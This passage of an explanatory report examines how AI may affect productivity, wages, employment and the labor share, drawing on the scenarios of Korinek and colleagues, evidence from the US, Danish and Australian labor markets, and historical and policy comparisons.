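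The paper's publisher, the Anthropic Institute, belongs to Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in people believing that AI is powerful, and some of the paper's inputs come from records of how people use Claude. But views within the company differ. According to Fortune (2026), Peter McCrory, a co-author of the paper, sees no disruption in the labor market data yet, while the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned of severe job losses. Several outside economists, including Acemoglu, Restrepo and Moll, commented on a draft, though Anthropic's accompanying web page, *What will our economic future look like?*, notes that nobody asked them to endorse the paper's conclusions.

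### From tasks to productivity

Like Korinek and Suh's model, this one divides jobs into tasks. The web page gives the example of a nurse. AI can't bathe a patient, but it can help the nurse draft discharge instructions, and it may record vital signs on its own. It may also create new tasks, such as checking how well an AI system decides which patients to see first.

Korinek and colleagues divide occupations into two groups. Cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62 percent of workers. All other occupations, such as construction and food service, employ the rest. In the model, AI can do or assist only cognitive work. Five inputs describe how far it gets:

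| | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's labor tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption: how often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per use, in logarithms | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that automates the task | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

A gain of 0.45 means that the cost of the task falls by 36 percent, and a gain of 0.80 means that it falls by 55 percent. Multiplying the first three inputs by labor's 60 percent share of income gives the approximate rise in productivity. For the substantial scenario:

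0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent

This is total factor productivity, the extra output the economy gets from the same amounts of labor and capital. The result is the same whether AI automates a task or helps a worker do it, as long as the cost saving is the same. The same calculation gives 0.7 percent for the modest scenario and 14 percent for the extreme one. Each input differs by at most a factor of three between those two scenarios, but the differences multiply to a factor of 20.

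GDP rises by more than productivity because firms also build more capital. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 14 percent larger than it would have been without AI. The extra capital accounts for about 5 percentage points of the 8.3 percent increase in GDP.

### Acemoglu's lower estimate

Acemoglu used the same kind of calculation in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) and found that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts the corresponding GDP gain at 1.1 to 1.6 percent. In the modest scenario, the gain reaches the top of that range by 2030.

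Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context and there may be no objective measure of success to learn from. The first draft of his paper put the total gain at 0.71 percent. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a Marginal Revolution blog post about that draft, calls an extra 0.71 percentage points of productivity growth *per year* plausible instead, which would be about ten times as much.

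Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over a decade already looks low. Korinek and colleagues judge that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of tasks, that people used it for 10 percent of the instances of those tasks, and that the gain per use was between 0.30 and 0.45. These values imply a productivity gain of 0.25 to 0.4 percent since 2024, roughly half of Acemoglu's limit for the whole decade. The 10 percent figure is partly guesswork, since surveys count the firms that use AI but not how often they use it. Still, the gain would stay within 0.66 percent only if the spread of AI slowed soon.

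### Who gains in each scenario

The model compares each scenario with a no-AI path, on which GDP grows by 2 percent a year. At the start of 2030 the results are:

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, relative to no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, relative to no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
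| Cognitive wage, relative to no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, relative to no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total labor income, relative to no AI | – | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income, relative to no AI | – | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

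In the extreme scenario, GDP is almost a third higher, but workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI because labor's share of income is a quarter smaller. The average wage for people with jobs rises by almost 10 percent, but about 8 percent fewer people have jobs.

Among workers, income moves from cognitive occupations to other occupations. Builders and electricians gain because their work complements what AI does. If AI speeds up the design and permitting of buildings, for example, more projects go ahead and construction firms need more people. Few office workers can retrain quickly enough to fill those jobs, so people who already have the skills can charge more.

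Since cognitive occupations employ 62 percent of workers today, most workers would earn less than without AI, and slightly less than in mid-2026, even though the average wage would rise. In the substantial scenario their wages are nearly the same as without AI, although about 4 percent of cognitive jobs disappear. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios arises after 2027, so data from 2026 can't rule out any of them.

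### Losing one job and finding another

Unemployment rises in the model because employers cut wages for cognitive work too slowly to keep everyone employed, and because the people they lay off have trouble finding other kinds of work.

In normal times, about one in seven unemployed people who find a job switch between the two groups of occupations. Korinek and colleagues reproduce this by assuming that an hour spent looking for work in the other group is only 17 percent as effective as an hour in one's own. They lower the figure to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one, because many people would be looking at once for jobs that employers had not yet created. Managers and professionals would probably find the move hardest, since only 10 percent of those who lose a job and find another leave cognitive work, compared with 28 percent of sales and office workers.

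How the loss divides between lower wages and unemployment depends on how fast wages adjust. In the extreme scenario:

| Speed at which cognitive wages adjust | Cognitive wage | Cognitive unemployment | Total cognitive pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | −42% | 2.6% | −43% |
| Half the gap closes each year (main case) | −11.5% | 17.9% | −31% |
| A tenth of the gap closes each year | +3% | 24.0% | −26% |

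Cognitive workers as a group lose less when wages adjust slowly. Employers can't easily do without the cognitive work that AI leaves to people, so higher wages add more to the group's total pay than job losses take away. But the loss then falls mainly on those without jobs, and the economy produces less.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) describes a historical parallel, the English Swing riots of 1830. Threshing machines had taken many farm laborers' winter work, and the laborers responded by smashing the machines and burning buildings. There were few or no riots in areas with plenty of other jobs.

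### Why wages depend on the supply of capital

Automation needs capital, such as data centers. As in the model by Moll and colleagues, savers provide more only in exchange for a higher return, so part of the gain from AI goes to them. To a first approximation:

change in average wage = share of tasks done with AI × gain per use − ⅔ × rise in the return on capital

The factor of two thirds is capital's 40 percent share of income divided by labor's 60 percent. In the substantial scenario, people use AI to assist with or automate 12 percent of tasks, with a gain of 0.45 per use, which would raise wages by 5.4 percent if the cost of capital stayed the same. But the return on capital before depreciation rises by about 4.5 percent, and two thirds of that rise, or 3 percentage points, comes off the wage gain. The full model gives a wage increase of 2.1 percent.

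The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of capital supply, the percentage by which the capital stock grows when the return to capital rises by 1 percent. Korinek and colleagues use 3 and also try other values:

| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wage, substantial scenario | −1.6% | +2.1% | +3.7% | +5.6% |
| Average wage, extreme scenario | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
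| Total labor income, extreme scenario | −17% | +0.5% | +7% | +17% |
| GDP, extreme scenario | +21% | +32% | +37% | +43% |
| Capital stock, extreme scenario | +34% | +56% | +67% | +82% |

Caselli and Manning proved that the average wage can't fall in the case shown in the last column. In the first column, wages fall in both scenarios, even though AI is as capable and as widely used as in the last.

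The main value of 3 is half of the long-run figure that Moll and colleagues use. Korinek and colleagues admit that 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They lean towards a high value because companies can build data centers within a year or two and borrow worldwide to pay for them.

A rough calculation suggests that this elasticity is too high for the extreme scenario. The model's capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so making it 56 percent larger takes extra investment equal to almost two years of GDP. The economy would have to invest about half of its GDP each year for three and a half years, on top of the roughly 24 percent the model implies it would invest anyway. Even with an elasticity of 1, it would have to invest an extra third or so of GDP each year. The substantial scenario requires roughly an extra eighth.

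Much of the money could come from abroad, but then much of the capital income would go abroad too. So if AI advanced as fast as in the extreme scenario, a fall in the average wage by 2030 seems at least as likely as the 10 percent rise in the main case. However, the model fixes AI adoption in advance, whereas a shortage of capital would probably slow it. Workers would then lose less, and the economy would end up closer to the substantial scenario.

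### So-so automation

Wages can also fall because a machine is only slightly better than the workers it replaces. Suppose a company pays workers $100 to do a task and a machine can do it for $90. The workers lose $100 in wages, while the company and its customers save only $10, which does little to create demand for other work. If the machine costs $37, the workers still lose $100, but the saving is $63. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies that displace workers but save little "so-so".

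The model's formulas show how much this matters. If everything except the cost saving stays as in the substantial scenario, and leaving aside unemployment and faster research, they give:

| Cost saving per use of AI | Return on capital | Average wage | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +4.4% | −2.1% | +6% |
| 36% (substantial scenario) | +4.6% | +1.7% | +9% |
| 63% | +4.7% | +6.8% | +12% |

Firms need about as much new capital for a mediocre machine as for an excellent one, so the return on capital rises by almost the same amount in each row. The rows differ only in the size of the gain available to pay for that rise.

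AI Frontiers concludes that if AI is going to outperform people at a task, workers are better off if it does so by a wide margin. Farm machines replaced nearly all farm workers, but they were so productive that food became cheap and people spent their money on other things. A pound of corn now costs about 10 cents at the farm, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4, mostly because people still do much of the work in between. The article predicts large savings wherever AI works, since computers are fast and electricity costs less than wages. This may be true for writing code, but the savings are smaller when someone has to check everything the AI produces.

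New tasks can make up for some of the displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that new tasks for people roughly kept pace with automation in the United States between 1947 and 1987, but came at only about half the rate of automation over the next thirty years. The substantial scenario assumes one new task for every four that AI automates. The formulas above give an average wage only 0.5 percent higher than without AI if there are no new tasks, and almost 5 percent higher if there is one for each automated task. MIT reports that Acemoglu doesn't think anyone yet knows where the new tasks will come from.

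Workers can lose a lot of income even if AI is only as capable as in the substantial scenario. In one combination of assumptions that Korinek and colleagues report, AI automates 90 percent of the tasks people use it for and creates no new ones, displaced workers are slow to find other work, and the elasticity of capital supply is 1. GDP is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but total labor income is about 7 percent lower. Restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84 percent of the extra output.

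### What Americans expect

In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults about the model's inputs: what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it, how much time it saves, whether it will work alone, and how long displaced workers will need to find a new occupation.

Respondents' opinions differ widely. While 39 percent expect AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, 40 percent think it never will. About 30 percent expect AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, and 49 percent expect it to cut the time at least in half. The median respondent expects AI to handle six of eight listed tasks by 2030, people to use it for 40 percent of what it can do, and a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation.

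Korinek and colleagues then ran the model on each person's answers. The median results are close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI, the average wage 2.6 percent higher and unemployment at 4.6 percent. For the middle half of respondents, the wage gain ranges from zero to 13 percent. According to Anthropic, about 10 percent of respondents hold views that fit the extreme scenario.

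The respondents did not predict these outcomes themselves, and only 3,259 of them answered every question used in the model. Their answers about AI's abilities also depend on how the question is worded. When cognitive workers were asked about the list of tasks, their median response implied that AI will be able to do 71 percent of cognitive work by 2030. When they were asked about their own working hours, their median answer was only 27 percent. Using 27 percent, with the other median answers unchanged, would cut the productivity gain from about 4.6 percent to 1.8 percent. The survey is therefore weak support for the substantial scenario in particular.

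### Robots, slumps and individual workers

The model stops at 2030 mainly because it leaves out rapid progress in robotics. This omission matters most for the workers who gain in the extreme scenario, whose wages rise by a third because AI can't do their work and few others can move into it. If robots could do much of that work, these workers would lose their advantage and displaced office workers would have fewer jobs to move into. If wages and employment outside cognitive work merely stayed on the no-AI path, total labor income in the extreme scenario would fall by 19 percent instead of staying level.

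The model also assumes that someone buys everything the economy can produce. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, points out that people who lose their jobs normally spend less, so others lose their jobs too. Heavy investment could hide this problem for a while, since building data centers and power plants creates demand. A slump would be more likely if the building stopped while many office workers were still unemployed. In a slump, the model would understate unemployment and overstate GDP.

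Nolan also reports that Moll and another economist, Alex Imas, reject forecasts of double-digit growth within the next decade. Moll lists five things that would all have to happen for growth to explode:

1. Automation spreads much faster than it has in the past.
2. People keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap.
3. There is enough demand for all the new output.
4. No major cyber incident destroys trust and investment.
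5. AI begins to improve itself by automating research.

Other economists think the model is too cautious, particularly about research. In the extreme scenario, AI's contribution to research makes the stock of ideas only 0.6 percent larger by 2030, because physical work still holds research back and because new ideas don't make AI better at automating tasks. Several reviewers told Anthropic that this might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. In a model by the research group Epoch AI, growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. In the extreme scenario, AI automates 27 percent of tasks and growth is 15 percent.

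Finally, the model assumes that everyone in a group of occupations earns the same wage, including workers who have just joined it. In the extreme scenario, a laid-off software engineer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an experienced electrician's pay, which is a third higher than it would be without AI. Real career changers start near the bottom. Korinek and colleagues cite studies in which displaced workers who found new jobs earned 10 to 20 percent less than before, with the largest losses among those who changed occupation. The model therefore probably understates how much displaced workers lose, even if its averages are right.

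## Wages, jobs and the labor share in the data so far

By late 2026, economists had almost four years of data since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Workers' share of US income has fallen to a record low, but it has been falling for decades, and AI's part in the latest drop is unclear. Studies have found no widespread job losses. The clearest warning sign is that American companies have hired fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI.

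### A moving record

The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the US labor share at 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest on record, and will revise that figure on December 8. Such revisions can be as large as the changes from one quarter to the next. McGeever's *US workers' share of GDP at an all-time low* reported a record low of 53.8 percent early in the year. A few months later, the record low was 54.1 percent because the bureau had raised the earlier figure, according to Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity*. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) gives 52.9 percent for the second quarter. The bureau must have raised that figure too, since 53.0 percent is now the record low.

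Economic models often start from a labor share of 60 percent, as the scenarios for the United States to 2030 do. This differs from the bureau's figure partly because the bureau's series covers only nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76 percent of GDP. The series leaves out government and nonprofit organizations, where pay makes up most of measured output, but also owner-occupied housing, which involves almost no pay.

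Differences in coverage probably can't explain the whole gap between 53 and 60 percent. If labor receives 53 percent of the income in three quarters of the economy, it would have to receive more than 80 percent in the rest to bring the total to 60. That seems too high for a group that includes housing. Some measures also subtract wear and tear on buildings and equipment from output. If wear and tear equals 12 percent of output, pay that is 53 percent of output before the subtraction is 60 percent after it. The 60 percent figure is also a round number, closer to labor's past share than to its current one.

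Forecasts depend on the labor share they start from. With a labor share of 53 percent, the factor of two thirds in the approximate wage formula from the scenarios to 2030 rises to almost nine tenths, and the wage gain calculated for the substantial scenario falls from 2.4 to 1.4 percent.

### Why the labor share has fallen

After the Second World War, American workers received about 65 percent of income. Their share has since fallen, and the economist Brent Neiman thinks technology is probably the most important reason. His earlier research found that labor shares had fallen in most of the countries it covered, including Germany and Japan, which had strong unions or labor laws, as well as China and India, which did not. The fall was generally largest where the price of computing and communications equipment had dropped fastest, which suggested that firms were replacing workers with machines.

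This explanation fits poorly with most estimates, which find that capital and labor are complements. If they are, cheaper equipment alone should have raised labor's share. The explanation is more plausible if new technology also lets machines take over tasks from workers. In Korinek and Suh's model, this automation can lower labor's share even when tasks are strong complements.

A rival explanation is market power. A few companies dominate industries such as airlines, wireless service and internet search, and corporate profits recently reached a record share of GDP. Firms with little competition can set prices further above cost, which leaves a smaller share of revenue for workers.

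Neiman answers that high profits are ambiguous, and gives the example of a furniture maker. If the company rents its factory, its profit is what remains after paying for materials, wages and rent. If it owns the factory, its reported profit includes the rent it is in effect paying itself. Suppose the company owns its factory and machines, and has 100 left after paying for materials. If 60 goes to wages, its reported profit is 40. If the share going to wages then falls to 55, the profit share rises to 45, whether the company has bought machines that replace workers or has started to overcharge its customers.

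Several smaller explanations concern what the statistics count. Housing has become more expensive, so its owners receive more rental income, though this matters less for the bureau's series, which leaves out owner-occupied homes. US tax law has encouraged owners of small businesses to pay themselves in profits instead of wages. Statisticians also began counting spending on software as investment in 1999 and spending on research in 2013. Suppose an economy pays 60 in wages and produces 5 of software for business use and 95 of other goods. Counting the software as investment instead of a running cost raises measured output from 95 to 100, so labor's share falls from 63 to 60 percent even though wages are unchanged.

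Neiman points out that these explanations don't fit the declines in other countries or among the largest American companies, where housing and tax rules matter less. This is a good reason to doubt they are the main cause, but they could still account for part of the US decline. McGeever adds two other explanations, weaker bargaining power and globalization.

McGeever also cites figures from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, showing that productivity rose by more than 90 percent between 1980 and 2025 while hourly pay rose by 33 percent. A falling labor share can explain only part of that gap. To explain all of it, the share would have had to fall by about 30 percent, for instance from 65 to 46 percent of income. Differences between price measures and the institute's focus on typical workers, whose pay has grown more slowly than the average, explain some of the rest.

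Neiman considers technology a leading explanation for the rapid decline of the past five quarters. The argument is mainly that anyone who has used ChatGPT can see how much work AI could soon do, which makes an effect plausible but doesn't measure it.

The economist Paul Krugman describes how AI could hurt workers even if it never does anyone's job. Spending on data centers is crowding out investment in almost every other part of the economy, especially housing construction and manufacturing. A data center employs very few people for its cost, so the demand for labor grows more slowly than it would if the same money built factories or offices. Krugman expects slower wage growth and perhaps falling real wages, but not mass unemployment.

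A rough calculation suggests that diverting investment to data centers is much more likely to slow wage growth than to make wages fall on its own. In the scenarios to 2030, the capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of GDP. If data centers divert investment worth 2 percent of GDP from other uses each year, then after one year the rest of the economy has about 0.6 percent less capital than it would have had. With capital earning 40 percent of income, as in the earlier examples, wages are then about 0.2 percent lower. Real hourly pay grew by 1.0 percent over the past year, so the diversion would have cost workers perhaps a sixth of the raise they would otherwise have had. The loss would build up if the boom continued, but the boom can't explain a decline in the labor share that began decades earlier.

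### Young workers in the United States

The most discussed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month through June 2026. They divide occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

Since ChatGPT's release, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent.

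The 19 percent figure measures how far young people's employment in exposed occupations fell relative to less exposed ones, not the share who lost their jobs. Suppose programming and nursing would each have employed 100 young people, but 10 of the would-be programmers became nurses instead. There would then be 90 programmers and 110 nurses, a gap of 18 percent, with nobody out of work. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed occupations made up for about two thirds of the decline in exposed ones, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 2 percent. That is still a poor result, since employment grew in every older age group.

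Companies have mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying more of them off. Base pay has hardly changed, although the data don't include bonuses or shares, which matter most in highly paid occupations. Employment has fallen mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and is flat or rising where they mainly use it to assist their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. Exposed occupations employ many college graduates, and when they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups falls from 18 to 9 percent. The smaller estimate is closer to the truth if recent graduates are struggling for a reason other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's own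 effect.

The pandemic also distorted the starting point. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed ones until mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. Some of that fall reversed the earlier rise, but relative employment was back to its pre-rise level by November 2022 and then kept falling for more than three years, which a return to normal doesn't explain.

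ADP's clients are also larger than the average US firm. From 2022 to 2024, the employment gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 percent in the payroll data but only about 2 percent in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 percent. They disagree most in education, health care and public administration. The decline in young office workers' employment is therefore better established than any figure for the whole economy.

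### Denmark and Australia

Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, whether or not employers there use it. To find out which employers were using AI, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software development, accounting and teaching. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

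Humlum and Vestergaard find no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours, and their data rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent in either direction. They compared how pay changed after ChatGPT's release for workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement and for similar workers who didn't use them. The users earned about 9 percent more, but they had already earned that much more before ChatGPT existed. Even people who reported saving more than an hour a day had no detectable gain in pay.

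One reason may be that 85 percent of users spent the time they saved on other tasks for the same employer. Some also had new work to do, such as checking what the AI had written. AI users were more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Chatbots may be helping people enter better-paid work, but people often change occupation because the new job pays more.

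The Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *AI and employment in Australia* (2026) reports that, between November 2022 and February 2026, national employment grew by 5.6 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 9.5 percent in the least exposed fifth. The department's statistical model, which compares these trends with earlier ones, implies that an occupation with exposure one standard deviation above average had about 2 percent fewer workers by February 2026 than it would otherwise have had.

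That result loses statistical significance with two other measures of exposure, or when the department leaves the pandemic out of the period before ChatGPT. Many of the most exposed jobs, such as filing clerk and keyboard operator, had been declining for years. Employment of Australians aged 20 to 24 has grown slightly faster than that of older people.

### Why the studies disagree

Humlum and Vestergaard find that young Danes' employment in exposed occupations has also declined, but just as much at workplaces that didn't encourage AI use as at those that did. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for weak youth hiring, because if AI were replacing junior staff, the firms that use it should be cutting back most.

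AI could still be responsible if firms cut hiring before they adopt it. Suppose two firms each used to hire ten graduates a year. One adopts AI and cuts its intake to eight, and the other also cuts to eight because it expects to adopt AI soon. Comparing them shows no effect, although AI has led them to hire four fewer graduates a year. Humlum and Vestergaard look for signs of this problem and find that their 11 occupations kept a stable share of about 20 percent of all hours and earnings in Denmark. That makes a large general effect unlikely, but young workers are too small a group to infer much about them from the total.

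The American comparison, by contrast, would detect a cutback by all employers in an occupation, but it also picks up anything else that affects exposed occupations. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that the real cause may be working from home, which is common in the same occupations and makes it harder to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that adjusting for remote work narrows their gap only from 18 percent to about 15 percent. They suspect that the two studies differ because Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and job postings instead of payrolls.

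The data also cover different periods. The Danish records stop at the end of 2024, while the American shortfall grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. A Danish study with the same design and newer data might find something different. The Australian figures combine young people in all occupations, so they don't directly show whether those in exposed occupations are falling behind. The department mentions another study, based on Australian administrative records, that found some signs of lower hiring rates for exposed young workers.

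### Who receives the extra income

Johnston and Makridis (2026), in *AI, Output, and Employment*, study whole industries instead of workers or firms. They use records covering almost all US employers from 2017 to 2024 to test whether output grew faster where an industry's pre-pandemic mix of occupations made it more exposed to AI. The same industry's exposure can differ between states because, for instance, oil companies in Texas employ a different mix of programmers and other staff than those in Oklahoma.

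In an article about the research, Makridis and Johnston report that industries with exposure one standard deviation higher produced about 10 percent more by 2024. They employed 3.9 percent more people and paid 4.8 percent more in total wages. If wages start at 60 percent of output, the split of the gain is:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Total wages | 60 | 62.9 | +2.9 |
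| Everything else | 40 | 47.1 | +7.1 |

Labor receives about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output, and its share of output falls from 60 to about 57 percent. That is a fall of about three percentage points, or five percent of the original share, though Makridis and Johnston describe it as five percentage points. Pay per worker in these industries rises by a little under 1 percent, while output per worker rises by almost 6 percent.

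The 29-cent figure depends heavily on the estimated gain in output. The working paper's abstract gives a gain of 7 percent instead of 10. With the same increase in wages, labor would receive 41 cents of each extra dollar. Some of the remainder pays for computers and other equipment, so not all of it is profit.

Employment rose by about 4 percent where AI needs a person to work with it. Employment didn't change significantly where AI can work by itself, and total wages there fell slightly. The employment gains were mostly in states where workers changed jobs often before AI arrived, which suggests that workers benefit by moving to growing firms and new roles.

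These findings are compatible with the decline in young people's hiring, because an industry may add jobs in some occupations while it hires fewer beginners in others. Makridis and Johnston suggest that collective bargaining, which covers about 82 percent of Danish workers and 12 percent of Americans, may explain why pay didn't respond in Denmark. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect even in occupations where workers negotiate their own pay, such as software development.

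The main reason to doubt the study is that the effects begin in 2021, before ChatGPT. Makridis and Johnston attribute the early effects to business tools such as GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code, but few workers used such tools in 2021. The pandemic was also changing demand for office and digital work that year, and the payroll data show that exposed occupations had already boomed. The study allows for shocks that hit a whole state or a whole industry, but not for shocks that hit particular industries harder in particular states. The safest finding seems to be that output grew faster than pay in exposed industries, though it is less certain how much of this was due to AI.

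### Engels' pause

Wages have lagged behind output for a long time before. The usual example is Britain during the early Industrial Revolution, a period the economic historian Robert Allen named "Engels' pause" in a 2009 article. Friedrich Engels, later Karl Marx's co-author, had described the misery of English workers in a book of 1845. Allen's figures show two very different periods:

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage | Implied change in labor's share |
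|---|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% | −23% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% | +17% |

The last column follows from the wage identity if wages and output are measured in the same prices. Over the whole 120 years, wages grew almost as much as output. But in the first 60 years, longer than most working lives, they grew only about 0.2 percent a year.

Allen's explanation resembles the models in which capital responds slowly. New machinery increased the demand for capital, but most saving came from people who already owned property. The rate of profit doubled, and these owners reinvested much of the gain. Once they had built up enough capital, wages began to rise with productivity.

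Historians dispute whether wages stagnated and, if so, for how long. In 1983 Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated that workers' real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein, whose wage series Allen used, recalculated the cost of living in 1998 and found that workers' living standards rose by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf argued in 2019 that daily wages are a poor guide to yearly income, because people worked more days a year in the industrial era than earlier estimates assumed. Their series, based on men hired by the year, shows growth starting much earlier. However, someone who earns more by working more days is not better off in the same way as someone whose hourly pay has risen.

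Machines may also not be the only reason wages trailed output. England's population roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840, which increased the supply of workers. Britain was at war with France for much of the first half of that period, and from 1815 tariffs on imported grain kept bread expensive. The British case shows that wages can trail output for decades during an industrial revolution, but not that new technology always has this effect.

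### From today's AI to far more capable AI

Payroll records through June 2026 show that AI has not yet replaced a large part of the American workforce, but large losses could still come later. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* argues that any lasting effect of current language models would probably take years to appear in employment or productivity statistics, and that even the most robust early finding deserves skepticism.

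AI is also changing faster than researchers can measure its effects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI's success rate on a set of software engineering problems rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. Most of the Danish evidence concerns chatbots that answered workers' questions, so it is of little use for judging the effects of agents that complete whole projects.

Even a long record of rising wages would not show whether workers will ultimately gain from AI. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise through most of automation and then collapse, so someone who studied only the rise would conclude that automation is very good for workers. Britain's later wage growth is a limited guide too, because the new factories still needed people to run them.

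If AI were beginning to replace workers on a large scale, the decline should spread from young workers to experienced ones and from reduced hiring to layoffs, and firms that use AI should start to cut more jobs than firms that don't. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations says it would be more confident that AI was holding back employment if several measures of exposure showed the same result. Pay may react late. In Johnston and Makridis's data, wages began to rise a year after output and employment, and employers often find it easier to stop hiring than to cut existing employees' pay.

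## Proposals for sharing the gains

The winners from AI can fully compensate the losers only under certain conditions, which Korinek and Stiglitz work out. Other economists have since compared ways to compensate them, from taxes on capital to guaranteed jobs.

### When everyone can gain

Suppose a new technology raises total output from 100 to 110. Workers' income falls from 60 to 50, while innovators' income rises from 40 to 60. If innovators give workers 10, workers have 60 again and innovators have 50, which is still 10 more than before. When total output grows and transfers are costless, innovators can always compensate workers fully and still come out ahead.

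In practice, the taxes that pay for transfers can discourage work and investment. If innovators lose $1.50 for every dollar that reaches workers, full compensation costs them 15 and leaves them with 45, which is still more than the 40 they had before the technology. If they lose $2.50 per dollar, it costs 25 and leaves them with 35. No transfer can then make both groups better off, and workers have good reason to oppose the technology. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that this makes the Luddites, who resisted textile machines in England, rational.

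Even transfers that cost nothing to make may not be enough when markets work badly. In the 1920s, better farming methods made food prices collapse. Many farmers couldn't borrow the money to move to a city. Because they were poorer, they also bought fewer factory goods, so city workers lost income too. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest this as one explanation of the Great Depression.

If people could have bought insurance before they knew whether they would be workers or innovators, they would have agreed that the winners should pay the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore see compensation as a substitute for a missing insurance market. They use the example of Bill Gates to answer the objection that innovators who must share their gains will try less hard. They doubt that he would have behaved very differently if he had known that the government would take half of everything he earned above $10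 billion.

### Taxing windfalls

A tax does no damage if it falls on income that people would have received whatever they did. In the model of machine workers, adding 100 machines cut people's total pay from 60 to about 45 and raised capital's earnings from 40 to about 61. If the government takes 15 of the extra 21 and gives it to workers, they recover their loss and owners still have about 46. The tax can't discourage anyone from building this capital, because it already exists.

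The difficulty is telling old capital from new. Wages recover in that example only because the higher return leads investors to double the capital stock. If the government also took the whole windfall from new capital, nobody would have a reason to build more, and wages would stay low.

Land doesn't have this problem, because nobody has to build it. When production also needed land, people's pay ended up at 56 instead of 60, and the rent on land rose from 10 to 19. Taxing less than half of the increase in rent would make up the lost pay.

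Trammell and Patel agree that land can't be moved abroad, but they point out that a tax on natural resources can't raise more than those resources earn, which is now about 5 percent of global income. It is also hard to separate the value of a field from the value of its irrigation system. A land tax could therefore make up for a small fall in wages but couldn't replace most wage income, at least until land earned a much larger share of global income.

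Where direct compensation is impossible, Korinek and Stiglitz suggest changing patent law. Shorter patents make new products cheaper sooner, which helps workers as consumers, but they also weaken the incentive to invent. Their formal example therefore takes the opposite approach and combines longer patents with a tax on capital. Longer patents encourage companies to develop more machine workers, which lowers wages, and the tax makes up the difference:

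workers' income = wages + tax per unit of capital × capital stock

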